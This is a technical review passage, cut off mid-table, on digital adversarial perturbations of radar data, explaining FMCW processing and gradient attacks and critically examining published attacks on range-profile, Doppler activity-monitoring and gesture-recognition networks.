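# Digital adversarial perturbations of radar range-Doppler maps, spectrograms and point clouds

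## How radar data reach a neural network and how gradient attacks change them

Digital adversarial perturbations of radar data are small changes to a recorded radar measurement, chosen to make a neural network mislabel a measurement it would otherwise label correctly. The sensors are mostly millimetre-wave radars, small devices that work at wavelengths of a few millimetres. The review *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes such radars on the outside of cars, where they detect other road users, and inside the cabin, where they detect breathing and heartbeat. In homes, they can recognise hand gestures without the loss of privacy that comes with a video camera. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) had this use in mind when they attacked radar networks in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation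 to interpretability*.

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that a change too small for the eye to see can alter the label an image network assigns. Since about 2019, researchers have asked whether the same holds for radar. The answer depends in part on which kind of radar data the network reads, because the signal passes through several transforms between the antenna and the network, and each produces different numbers for an attacker to change.

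### From the chirp to the radar tensor

A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar transmits a tone whose frequency rises steadily. Engineers call one such sweep a chirp. Iovescu and Rao (2020), in the Texas Instruments primer *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, take as their example a chirp that starts at 77 GHz and climbs by 4 GHz in 40 microseconds, a slope $S$ of 100 MHz per microsecond. An object at distance $d$ sends the chirp back after a delay $\tau = 2d/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. By then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. A circuit called the mixer combines the outgoing and the returning signal and produces a new one at the difference of their frequencies. Both frequencies climb at the same slope, so the difference (the beat frequency) stays constant:

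$$f_b = S\tau = \frac{2Sd}{c}$$

Each object produces a tone whose frequency depends on the object's distance. When there are several objects, a Fourier transform of the samples taken during one chirp, called the range FFT (fast Fourier transform), separates their tones into peaks, one for each distance.

How close together can two objects stand before their peaks merge? A Fourier transform over an interval $T_c$ can separate tones that differ by at least $1/T_c$. Setting $2S\,\Delta d/c = 1/T_c$, and noting that the bandwidth of the sweep is $B = S T_c$, gives the range resolution:

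$$\Delta d = \frac{c}{2B}$$

Only the bandwidth counts. The duration of the chirp and its starting frequency drop out, as the derivation in *SpINR* (2025) makes explicit.

Velocity comes from the phase of the tone, which for an object at distance $d$ is $4\pi d/\lambda$, with $\lambda$ the wavelength. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm. An object that moves by a single millimetre therefore turns the phase by about half a cycle. The same movement shifts the beat frequency of the primer's chirp by less than 700 Hz, while the range FFT can only separate tones 25,000 Hz apart. Phase thus registers motion that the position of the range peak cannot show. To exploit this the radar sends a run of $N$ chirps, called a frame. From one chirp to the next, an object with radial velocity $v$ advances the phase by $4\pi v T_c/\lambda$, and a second Fourier transform, taken across the chirps at each range,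 turns this steady rotation into a peak at the right velocity. The output is the range-Doppler map, a grid with distance on one axis and radial velocity on the other. Its velocity resolution depends on the length of the whole frame, $T_f = N T_c$:

$$\Delta v = \frac{\lambda}{2T_f}$$

The measurable speed also has an upper limit of $\lambda/4T_c$, about 24 m/s for chirps 40 microseconds apart, because once the phase changes by more than half a cycle between chirps, the direction of the change becomes ambiguous.

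A radar with a 77 GHz carrier (wavelength 0.0039 m), a bandwidth of 1 GHz and a frame of 20 ms has a range resolution of $3\times10^8/(2\times10^9) = 0.15$ m and a velocity resolution of $0.0039/(2\times0.02) \approx 0.097$ m/s. These are the dimensions of one cell in the range-Doppler map. A hand fills about one cell in range but crosses about ten in velocity as it accelerates from rest to 1 m/s, so most of what distinguishes one gesture from another lies along the Doppler axis.

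A radar needs more than one receiving antenna to measure direction. A reflection arriving at an angle $\theta$ travels slightly further to one antenna than to its neighbour, and over a spacing $l$ the extra path shifts the phase by $2\pi l \sin\theta/\lambda$. A third Fourier transform, across the antennas, converts this shift into angle. Yao and colleagues give the angular resolution as $\lambda/(N_a l\cos\theta)$ for $N_a$ antennas. Automotive radars resolve angle less finely than range or velocity. For example, eight antennas half a wavelength apart can separate objects a quarter of a radian (14 degrees) apart, which at 20 m is a gap of 5 m, wider than a traffic lane.

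Together, the three transforms turn raw data indexed by sample, chirp and antenna into a radar tensor indexed by range, velocity and azimuth. Radars with vertically stacked antennas add elevation as a fourth axis. Many networks take as input a two-dimensional slice or projection of this tensor, such as a range-Doppler or range-azimuth map.

Real objects are not points. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*, write the signal at the $k$-th antenna as a sum over all the small surfaces $i$ of a target:

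$$s(t,k) \approx \sum_i P_i \exp\!\left(-j2\pi\left(S\,\frac{2d_i}{c}\,t + \frac{k\,l\cos a_i}{\lambda}\right)\right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the amplitude of the echo from one surface, $d_i$ is the surface's distance and $a_i$ is its angle from the line of the antennas. The Fourier transform is linear, so the tensor is also a sum of one contribution per surface. The waveform and the antennas determine the shape of each contribution. Anything an adversary adds to the scene must produce a contribution of that shape, but direct edits to the tensor do not have to.

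### What each step discards

The Fourier transforms are reversible, so by themselves they leave the complex-valued tensor with the same information as the raw samples. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranks raw samples first among network inputs for the phase and weak returns they retain, although they depend heavily on the waveform, antenna layout and calibration.

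The processing first loses significant information when it keeps only the power of each cell, the squared magnitude of a complex number, and discards the phase. Power maps suit networks designed for images, but the phase differences between antennas carry the direction of a target. A power map computed from one antenna therefore contains no direction, and no one can reconstruct the samples from it. Yao and colleagues describe a detector that recognised objects more accurately because it kept the complex values, including phase, of its range-azimuth input.

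Reflected power also varies enormously between a lorry and a pedestrian, and many pipelines compress it with a logarithm. *STAR* (Song, Paek and Kong, 2026) does this to keep strong reflections from masking weak ones. The logarithm discards no information, but adding a fixed amount to a cell on a logarithmic scale multiplies its power, so perturbations of the same size can add a trivial or a huge amount of energy, depending on the cell's original power.

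For gait and gestures the processing often takes a different turn after the range FFT. It follows the complex value $s_n$ of a range cell from chirp to chirp and applies a short-time Fourier transform, that is, a Fourier transform of one short stretch at a time:

$$X(m,f) = \sum_n s_n\, w(n - mH)\, e^{-j2\pi f n}$$

The window $w$ selects a stretch of chirps and moves forward by $H$ chirps at each step $m$. The squared magnitude of $X$, with frequency converted to velocity, is the micro-Doppler spectrogram. A walking pedestrian leaves a periodic trace in it, as *Radar-Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2023) illustrates. At 77 GHz, a 20 ms window resolves velocity to 0.1 m/s, while a 200 ms window resolves it ten times more finely but blurs the swing of a leg. The spectrogram omits phase. It also omits distance, since it is computed from one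 range cell or a sum over several.

The reduction that discards the most data turns a map into a point cloud. A threshold detector goes through the cells and keeps those that stand out from their surroundings. The usual kind is a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector. For each cell under test, it estimates the background level $Z$ from nearby reference cells, skipping the immediate neighbours, and reports a detection if the cell's power exceeds $\alpha Z$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed factor. In the simplest version, $Z$ is the average of the reference cells. If sixteen reference cells each hold noise of power 1 and $\alpha$ is 4, the threshold is 4 and the detector reports a pedestrian's return of 20. If a lorry's return of 100 then falls in one of the sixteen cells, the threshold rises to about 29 and the detector misses the pedestrian. Yao and colleagues identify this masking of one object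 by another as the main defect of averaging detectors, and describe variants that sort the reference cells by power and use the value at a chosen rank as $Z$.

The detections that pass the threshold form a short list, each with a position and usually a radial velocity and a radar cross-section, which estimates how strongly the object reflects. The network never receives returns below the threshold. Song and colleagues trained the selection of points jointly with the object detectors that use them, so that it kept points for their usefulness as well as their strength. On K-Radar, a public set of driving recordings, their system reached an average precision of 74.3 in bird's-eye view, 5.6 points better than the previous best. Part of that gain came from a new detector they built, but the selected points also helped most of the existing detectors they tried, which suggests that the usual threshold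 removes returns a network could have used.

The threshold also hinders gradient attacks. It is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attack cannot pass through it without a substitute gradient. The simplest approach is to alter the points after the detector has produced them. Wu and colleagues caution that antenna layout, threshold settings and proprietary post-processing differ between devices, and that a network may learn features specific to one pipeline instead of the general structure of radar data. The same caution applies to attacks.

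### Why many tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that has been changed slightly, in a direction chosen to cause an error, so that the model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the explanation that most later work starts from. They argued that ordinary linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples when the input has enough dimensions, whereas earlier explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

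Take a classifier that computes a score $w^\top x + b$ from an input $x$ and decides by its sign. An attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$, but may change no single cell by more than $\epsilon$. The score then moves by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ uses the whole allowance and has the same sign as the weight, so the best choice is $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the score moves by

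$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

The sum of the absolute weights is their L1 norm. If the weights have an average size $m$ over $n$ cells, the movement is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of cells even though the limit on each cell stays the same.

Small changes to a radar tensor can add up because it has many cells. The gesture recordings of Ozbulak and colleagues consist of 50 range-Doppler frames of 80 by 126 cells, or $n = 504{,}000$ numbers between 0 and 1. If a linear classifier on this input has weights of size $m = 0.01$, half of them positive and half negative, an attacker can move its score by 15 by changing each cell by $\epsilon = 0.003$ in the direction set by the sign of its weight. That change is less than one grey level in an 8-bit picture. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02. Matching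 the signs therefore increases the effect by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, about 700 here, which is why a network that copes well with noise may still fail under attack. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network trained on noisy handwritten digits still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial ones, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network trained without noise.

By the same calculation, an attacker gains less from perturbing a point cloud. Two hundred detections with five values each make 1,000 numbers, so the factor falls to about 32. This holds only for a linear score and an attacker who does not change the number of points.

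The paper's evidence for the linear explanation is strong for linear models and more mixed for deep networks. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent error went to 99 per cent error under the attack, and the formula is exact for such a model. The deep network's 89.4 per cent error came from the same one-step method. But both results allowed each pixel to change by up to a quarter of the full brightness scale, which is a large change. The paper defends this limit on the ground that digits are nearly black and white, so people can still read them easily. Its best-known illustration, a photograph that an ImageNet network relabels, needs a limit of only 0.007. Deep networks are evidently linear enough near a given input for one step to do harm, though one step usually does less harm than the same limit allows.

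### The standard attacks

For a network in place of a linear score, the gradient takes over from the weights. Let $J(x,y)$ be the cost that training minimised, which is high when the network gives the true label $y$ a low probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step uphill:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Computing the gradient requires one backward pass through the network, as in training, except that the derivative is with respect to the input and the weights stay fixed.

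The gradient at the starting point soon goes out of date as the input moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore take many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recompute the gradient each time. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k,y)\big)\Big)$$

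The clipping keeps every cell within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the valid range of the data. To get a particular wrong label $t$, the attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ and reverses the sign, so that the steps reduce the loss for $t$. Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The single-step attack roughly halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest limit they tried, 2 grey levels out of 255, but larger limits made it little more effective until they exceeded 32. The iterated attack was more effective at every limit below about 48 and left the picture intact, so the linear approximation holds only near the original input.

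Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the customary test in 2017, is nearly the same algorithm. It usually starts from a random point inside the permitted region, often several times over, so as not to depend on one unlucky path:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k,y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the nearest permitted point. When the limit applies to each cell separately, projection clips each cell to its permitted range, and PGD without the random start is BIM. When the limit applies to the total size of the perturbation, projection scales down any perturbation that exceeds it, and each step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, rather than its sign.

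Those methods fix a limit and look for the most harmful input within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label $t$:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The $Z_i$ are the network's raw scores for each class, before it converts them to probabilities. While some other class scores higher than $t$, the function $f$ is positive, and the attack keeps changing the perturbation to lower it. Once $t$ leads by the margin $\kappa$, $f$ stops falling and only the size of $\delta$ can still be reduced. A larger $\kappa$ produces a more confident misclassification. The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search, in 20 rounds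 of up to 10,000 gradient steps each, which makes the attack far slower than BIM. To keep every cell between 0 and 1, they write the altered input as $\tfrac12(\tanh(u)+1)$ and search over $u$, which may take any value.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for $f$, and the best gave perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, the ordinary training loss that earlier papers had mostly used. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against it every time. A radar network's resistance to FGSM is therefore very weak evidence that it would resist stronger attacks.

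### Sizes and success rates

This literature commonly uses three measures of a perturbation's size, which Carlini and Wagner define as distances between the original and altered inputs. The L0 distance is the number of cells that changed. The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squares of all changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any one cell. FGSM and BIM use the L-infinity distance, and the attack just described minimises the L2 distance.

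Different norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. A change of 0.003 in every cell of the 504,000-cell gesture recording has an L-infinity size of 0.003 and an L2 size of 2.1, while a change of 0.5 in one cell has a size of 0.5 under both norms. An L2 size also means little without the size of the array, because spreading the same total over more frames changes each frame less. For photographs, the norms roughly approximate what a person would notice, though Carlini and Wagner concede that none does so perfectly. This justification is weaker for radar because hardly anyone looks at range-Doppler maps.

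Storage also limits attacks, because a perturbation smaller than the step between two representable values vanishes when a computer rounds the data. Carlini and Wagner round their results to whole grey levels before counting an attack as successful, and Ozbulak and colleagues do the same with radar frames. Ozbulak and colleagues also restrict values to between 0.31 and 0.83, the lowest and highest in their recordings, because radar noise keeps genuine frames from reaching pure black or pure white.

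The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so it automatically succeeds on every input the network already misclassifies. If a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, a perturbation of zero has a success rate of 20 per cent unless the researchers exclude those inputs. Excluding them matters for radar because the three gesture networks of Ozbulak and colleagues were only 67 to 74 per cent accurate on people who were not in the training data. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one chosen label, and existing errors inflate its success rate less. Kurakin and colleagues introduced their targeted version because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may produce only trivial errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

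Fixed-limit attacks are measured by their success rate at a stated perturbation size. Smallest-perturbation attacks almost always succeed given enough time, so the informative measure is instead the size of the perturbation they find.

### What a digital attacker knows and controls

All the formulas above need the gradient, and hence the network's weights, which the attacker has in a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and most often trains a substitute network, computes the perturbation on it and hopes that the perturbation also works on the real target. Researchers call this transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to different networks learning similar weights when trained on the same task, so that they are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. How well transfer works for radar has to be tested experimentally.

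Black-box attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target network. Ozbulak and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the least restrictive, the attacker knows the architecture and has data similar to the training data. In the next, the attacker has the training data but does not know the architecture. In the most restrictive, the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training data and has only similar recordings and a comparable network. Even this attacker knows details such as the frame format and the list of gestures.

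Time also limits an attacker. Ozbulak and colleagues give an attacker who alters frames in transit one second for each recording, enough for about 200 steps of BIM on their smaller network but only 72 of the Carlini–Wagner attack. A universal perturbation avoids this limit. The attacker uses many examples to compute a single pattern in advance that changes the label of most new inputs when added to them, so they don't need to compute a gradient during the attack. However, the pattern has to work on unseen inputs and generally must be larger.

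The digital threat model assumes that an attacker can alter the data cell by cell somewhere between the sensor and the network. In the smart home of Ozbulak and colleagues, this could happen at the radar as it forms the frames, on the link that carries them to a server in the house, or on the server just before the network reads them. Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish, for cars, between perturbing the input data directly and modifying the physical surroundings. To produce a chosen change in a map by altering raw samples, an attacker must calculate backwards through the radar's processing, which is unnecessary when altering the map itself.

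An attacker who can rewrite a radar's frames could replace "swipe left" with an old recording of "thumb up" without computing a perturbation. Small perturbations are useful only where something would detect that replacement, such as a check of the frames against a camera or against earlier frames. Kurakin and colleagues raised a related doubt about the image attacks of their day, nearly all of which assumed direct access to the input. That assumption suits spam filters and malware detectors better than machines that perceive the world through sensors.

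Digital attacks are also useful when no attacker can reach the server. Carlini and Wagner point out that a successful attack places an upper bound on a network's robustness, since the network can be no more robust than the smallest perturbation that defeats it. Used this way, a digital attack measures the network under conditions that favour the attacker as much as possible, but it does not measure the danger to a radar in use. The perturbation that defeats a range-Doppler network may put power into one velocity cell of one frame and take it out of the next, a pattern that no moving hand or metal plate in front of the antenna would produce.

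## 2019–2020: the first attacks, on range profiles and Doppler time series

The first radar networks to be attacked took one-dimensional inputs, either the profile of a single echo or a short stretch of output from a motion sensor. These inputs are small, which gives an attacker less advantage. Against a linear classifier, a perturbation that matches the signs of the weights is about 700 times more effective than random changes on the gesture recordings of Ozbulak and colleagues, but only 16 times more effective on a window of 256 samples. Attacks limited to small perturbations were therefore not certain to succeed.

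### Range profiles

A high-resolution range profile gives the strength of a target's echo at each distance, using range cells small enough that the target spans many of them. A radar with a bandwidth of 500 MHz, for example, has cells 0.3 m deep, so a transport aircraft 24 m long covers about 80 of them when seen nose-on. The peaks show where the strongly reflecting parts lie along the line of sight. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a paper on recognising targets through jamming, explains that such profiles appeal to military radar because they avoid the long collection of echoes that synthetic aperture radar (SAR) needs to build a two-dimensional image.

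Yuan, Wan and Chen (2019), in *Robust Attack on Deep Learning based Radar HRRP Target Recognition*, attacked a convolutional network that distinguished between the Yak-42 airliner, the An-26 transport and the Cessna S/II business jet. According to the review by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, this was the first time the standard image attacks were applied to range profiles. Goodwin and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, had already perturbed the complex-valued radar echoes of simulated targets, but during training, to make a classifier more robust.

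The attack of Yuan and colleagues was white-box and untargeted, and it changed every range cell. It modified FGSM so that the perturbation would still work if its position or strength was slightly off. An ordinary FGSM perturbation can lose much of its effect if the aircraft shifts by one cell, because every change then lands one cell away from where it should, and the effects largely cancel where neighbouring gradients have unrelated signs. Range profiles shift easily, and Gao and colleagues list sensitivity to translation, attitude and amplitude among the basic properties of these profiles.

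Gao and colleagues show one range profile of an An-26 that the network classified as a Yak-42 after the attack. This example shows that the attack can succeed, but not how often. Their review compares the range-profile attacks by target network, data and attacker's knowledge, but gives no success rates for them.

In *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed four attack methods. Two compute a perturbation for a single profile, using a binary search for untargeted attacks and an iterative method for targeted ones. The other two produce universal perturbations, either by combining several individual perturbations (untargeted) or by scaling a single one (targeted). The perturbations degraded recognition more than random noise did, and the universal ones also worked on new profiles and on other networks. The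 success of rescaling one profile's perturbation for use on others suggests that the network's gradients point in similar directions across many profiles, as the linear explanation of adversarial examples would predict.

Huang and colleagues describe their data as actual radar measurements. Gao and colleagues trace the data to MSTAR, a public collection of SAR images of military vehicles, from which researchers had recovered one-dimensional profiles. The target networks were a convolutional network and a fully connected one. Jinwei Wan, who co-wrote the 2019 attack paper with two colleagues, also produced universal perturbations in a 2020 doctoral thesis, this time for the aircraft data.

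Gao and colleagues consider perturbations that change every range cell hard to turn into a real signal, though they are simple to make on a computer. One reason is that the network's inputs are magnitudes, and FGSM lowers many of them. To lower a magnitude over the air, a transmitter would have to cancel part of the aircraft's own echo in that cell, with exactly the right phase. In 2022 Du and colleagues instead searched for the few cells where an added pulse would most disrupt classification, and their altered An-26 profile was classified as a Cessna.

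Work on range profiles has remained sparse. Gao and colleagues list only four attacks up to 2023 and knew of no defence. Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026), in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, have since tested a defence against FGSM, PGD and a transfer attack, using 6,000 measured profiles of three kinds of aircraft. They trained a small convolutional network on attacked profiles and placed a denoising network before it and an anomaly detector after it. Together these reduced the attack success rate to 9.2 per cent, but they also lowered accuracy on clean profiles by 2.1 percentage points and increased computing time by less than 20 per cent. An attacker who designed a perturbation to defeat all three parts of the defence might do better, as Carlini and Wagner did against defensive distillation.

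### A monitor for hospital patients

In *Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition* (2020), Yang, Zhao and Yan attacked the classification of human activity rather than aircraft. Others had attacked time-series classifiers in 2019, using data from vehicle sensors and food analysis, but Yang and colleagues knew of no earlier attack on Doppler-based activity recognition. Their system monitors a patient with two Doppler sensors and sends the data wirelessly. A simple Doppler sensor transmits at a constant frequency, so it cannot measure range. Its output depends on the phase of the echo, so it oscillates as the patient moves.

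The network had to recognise four states. In "lying on bed" the signal rises and falls regularly with the patient's breathing, in "turning on bed" it swings most widely, and in "walking in room" it varies irregularly. For "no vital signs" the experimenters recorded an empty room, and the signal is nearly flat.

The data came from 42 trials of 1,200 samples each, half for training and half for testing. Yang and colleagues cut each trial into windows of 256 samples, which gave 19,845 windows for each half. That is 945 per trial, the number produced by moving the window forward one sample at a time. A small network with two convolutional layers classified the windows directly, without converting them to spectrograms. It labelled 92.2 per cent of the test windows correctly. Combining the window labels within each trial by vote gave the right label for 20 of the 21 test trials (95.2 per cent).

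The attackers had full knowledge of the network and accepted any wrong label. They used FGSM, BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and chose the limit $\epsilon$ on the change to a sample according to the state. The table gives $\epsilon$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the unaltered signals, both in units of the sensor's analogue-to-digital converter, and the percentage of windows that the network labelled correctly. The ratio $\epsilon/\sigma$ is calculated from the paper's figures.

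| State | $\sigma$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon/\sigma$ | No attack | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 4.76 | 1.70 | 0.36 | 97.25 | 39.17 | 11.28 | 14.98 |
| Walking in room | 12.56 | 4.23 | 0.34 | 87.15 | 43.81 | 31.70 | 43.07 |
| Turning on bed | 166.42 | 25.43 | 0.15 | 90.96 | 69.59 | 55.98 | 41.82 |
| Lying on bed | 42.57 | 1.70 | 0.04 | 93.26 | 70.83 | 68.71 | 68.78 |

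The paper's headline result, that BIM can reduce accuracy "by as much as 85%", is for the "no vital signs" state, where accuracy falls from 97.25 to 11.28 per cent. Averaged over the four states, accuracy falls from 92 per cent to 56 under FGSM and to 42 under either of the iterative attacks. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally succeeds on almost every input if it runs long enough, so some windows probably survived it here because the search was short or the size of the change was capped.

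The medical worry is that the monitor could mistake a patient without vital signs for one lying in bed. Yang and colleagues' data contain no patient whose breathing or heartbeat had stopped, but they show an example in which the network mistakes an altered recording of an empty room for an occupied bed. They do not report how the wrong labels divided among the other three states, so the frequency of this error under attack is unknown.

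The signal from an empty room varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 4.76, nearly three times the change the attacker may make, yet the network still labels 97 per cent of the windows correctly. It copes with ordinary variation of that size but fails under a much smaller change in an adversarial direction. This partly makes up for the lack of a test with random noise, such as the one Huang and colleagues ran on range profiles.

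### Limits set state by state

The accuracies for the four states are hard to compare because the attacks were not equally strong. Yang and colleagues say they chose the limits from the range of the data. Yet "no vital signs" and "lying on bed" share the limit of 1.70, although the signal spans 80 units in the first and 564 in the second. They justify the much larger limit for "turning on bed" by saying it is under 1.5 per cent of that signal's range, but the limits for "no vital signs" and "walking in room" are larger shares of their signals' ranges, at 2.1 and 3.3 per cent.

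Dividing each limit by the signal's standard deviation gives a fairer comparison. FGSM moves every sample by exactly $\epsilon$, so the ratio compares the typical perturbation with the typical swing of the signal. It is $1.70/4.76 \approx 0.36$ for "no vital signs" and $1.70/42.57 \approx 0.04$ for "lying on bed". Accuracy after BIM rises as the ratio falls, from 11 per cent at 0.36 to 32 at 0.34, 56 at 0.15 and 69 at 0.04. FGSM gives the same order. The Carlini–Wagner attack does too, except that it reverses "walking in room" and "turning on bed", which are about one percentage point apart.

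On this reading, "lying on bed" may look robust only because the attack on it was weak. To match the ratio for "no vital signs", the attack's limit would have to be about 15 units, nine times the limit used.

Four states are too few to establish a rule, however. Four values fall into any given order by chance once in 24 times, and the agreement between FGSM and BIM adds little evidence because both attacked the same network with the same data and limits. The ratio also doesn't explain why accuracy after BIM differs by 20 points between "no vital signs" and "walking in room", which have almost the same ratio. The states may instead lie at different distances from the network's decision boundaries. Repeating the attacks at several limits for each state would distinguish the two explanations.

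Yang and colleagues also cite the signal's standard deviation, which hardly changes under attack, as evidence that their perturbations are small. For "no vital signs" it goes from 4.76 to 4.84 under BIM. But even a fairly large perturbation would change the standard deviation little. Adding an unrelated perturbation of $0.36\sigma$ to every sample would raise it by a factor of only $\sqrt{1 + 0.36^2} \approx 1.06$.

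### Few trials and overlapping windows

The 19,845 test windows come from only 21 trials and overlap heavily, so the experiment is far smaller than that count suggests. Neighbouring windows share 255 of their 256 samples, and without overlap the trials would yield only 84 windows. Each state has about five test trials, so one unusual recording could change that state's measured accuracy by many percentage points. Dividing the data by trial was sound, since dividing the windows at random would have put near-copies of the training data into the test set.

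Because the windows overlap, most samples belong to 256 of them. The attack perturbs each window separately, so it may raise a sample in one window and lower the same sample in the next. Software that intercepts the windows just before they enter the network could do this. An attacker on the wireless link, one of the entry points that Yang and colleagues propose, could send each sample only once and would need a single perturbation that works in all the windows containing that sample. This is a harder problem, and the reported accuracies do not cover it. Such an attacker would also have to choose the change to a sample before the rest of the window arrived, or delay the signal.

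The results also do not show whether voting would protect the monitor, because the paper reports accuracy under attack only for single windows. Voting might still give the right label in most "lying on bed" trials, since 69 per cent of those windows were classified correctly after BIM, but it could do so in very few "no vital signs" trials, where only 11 per cent were.

All the attacks required the network's weights. Yang and colleagues left black-box attacks and transfer to future work, and suspected that perturbations that fool several kinds of neural network might still fail against older classifiers using hand-designed features.

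## 2021: attacks on sequences of range-Doppler maps

Yang and colleagues assumed that attackers of their hospital monitor had the network's weights, and counted any wrong label as a success. In 2021, Ozbulak and colleagues tested attacks under harder conditions, on networks that recognise hand gestures from sequences of range-Doppler maps. The attacker had to make the network output a specific wrong label, usually within a second, and in most tests had to compute the perturbation on a substitute network.

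### Six gestures, nine people

The recordings come from a 77 GHz FMCW radar. According to the Belgian research centre imec, which publishes them, they contain 2,347 gestures by nine people. The six types of gesture are drumming, shaking, swiping left, swiping right, thumb up and thumb down. They range from swipes, which involve clear movement, to the nearly static thumb up.

Each network takes 50 frames of 80 by 126 cells. imec lists 25,244 frames for 28 minutes of recording, about 15 a second, so 50 frames last 3.3 seconds. The average gesture lasts 2.16 seconds, or 32 frames, and a swipe to the left averages 1.6 seconds, or 24 frames. Ozbulak and colleagues pad shorter gestures with copies of a single frame, the median of the whole data set, so about a third of a typical input is filler. If a gesture runs longer than 50 frames, they keep the middle 50.

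They trained three kinds of network. The smallest, a 3D-CNN with about 647,000 weights, applies convolutions across range, velocity and time together. A variant of ResNeXt, an image network with connections that skip layers, has 8.1 million weights and takes seven to nine times as long as the 3D-CNN to classify a gesture. The CNN-LSTM has 17.8 million weights and applies convolutions to each frame separately, then uses a recurrent layer to carry information from one frame to the next. Accuracy on the test recordings was 74 per cent for the 3D-CNN, 72 per cent for the ResNeXt variant and 67 per cent for the CNN-LSTM.

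Ozbulak and colleagues trained each kind of network twice, using gestures from different people each time. One training set holds 1,050 gestures by persons 2, 6, 8 and 9, and the other holds 1,297 gestures by the remaining five people. According to imec's counts, person 2 alone made 523 of the gestures in the smaller set.

This division affects the transfer tests. The attacks started from recordings that the network had not seen in training, but the two training sets together include all nine people. So whenever a perturbation was transferred between networks trained on different sets, one of those networks had trained on the clean recording. Networks tend to be more confident about recordings they have trained on, so if that network was the target, the reported transfer rates may be too low.

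### The attacker's knowledge and limits

To represent each level of the attacker's knowledge, Ozbulak and colleagues chose one network to compute the perturbation on and one to attack. These were the same network in the white-box tests, but in the black-box tests they differed in architecture, in the people whose data they were trained on, or in both.

The supplement to the paper ranks four goals by difficulty: lowering the network's confidence, causing any wrong label, causing a chosen wrong label, and causing a chosen wrong label while changing only part of the input. Ozbulak and colleagues tested the two hardest, so all their attacks were targeted, although later work has described them as untargeted. Because a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label, the network's ordinary errors add little to the success rates. If the attacker picks one of the five wrong labels at random,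 a network that is 72 per cent accurate will give that label to only about 6 per cent of unaltered recordings.

Ozbulak and colleagues required BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack to produce whole grey levels within the value range of genuine recordings. They also limited computing time to one second, enough for about 200 steps of BIM or 72 of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the 3D-CNN. They set this time limit because they assumed that frames pass from the radar to the network without delay.

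Each step of BIM changed a cell by 0.0015, which is 0.38 of a grey level, although the paper describes it as half. Rounding erases a single step of that size, so a cell changes by one grey level only after at least two steps in the same direction.

### Results of 1,000 attempts

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 attempts that produced the chosen label, with the median L2 size of the successful perturbations in brackets. The last column is for an attack on the filler frames, explained below.

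| Target network's training people | Computed on → tested on | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | Filler only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 3D-CNN → itself | 100 (0.79) | 97 (0.50) | 84 (3.34) |
| White-box | ResNeXt → itself | 100 (0.19) | 99 (0.17) | 74 (3.07) |
| White-box | CNN-LSTM → itself | 100 (0.26) | 84 (0.30) | 78 (4.47) |
| Different | 3D-CNN → 3D-CNN | 79 (2.27) | 54 (0.72) | 68 (3.47) |
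| Different | ResNeXt → ResNeXt | 35 (0.24) | 31 (0.20) | 51 (4.19) |
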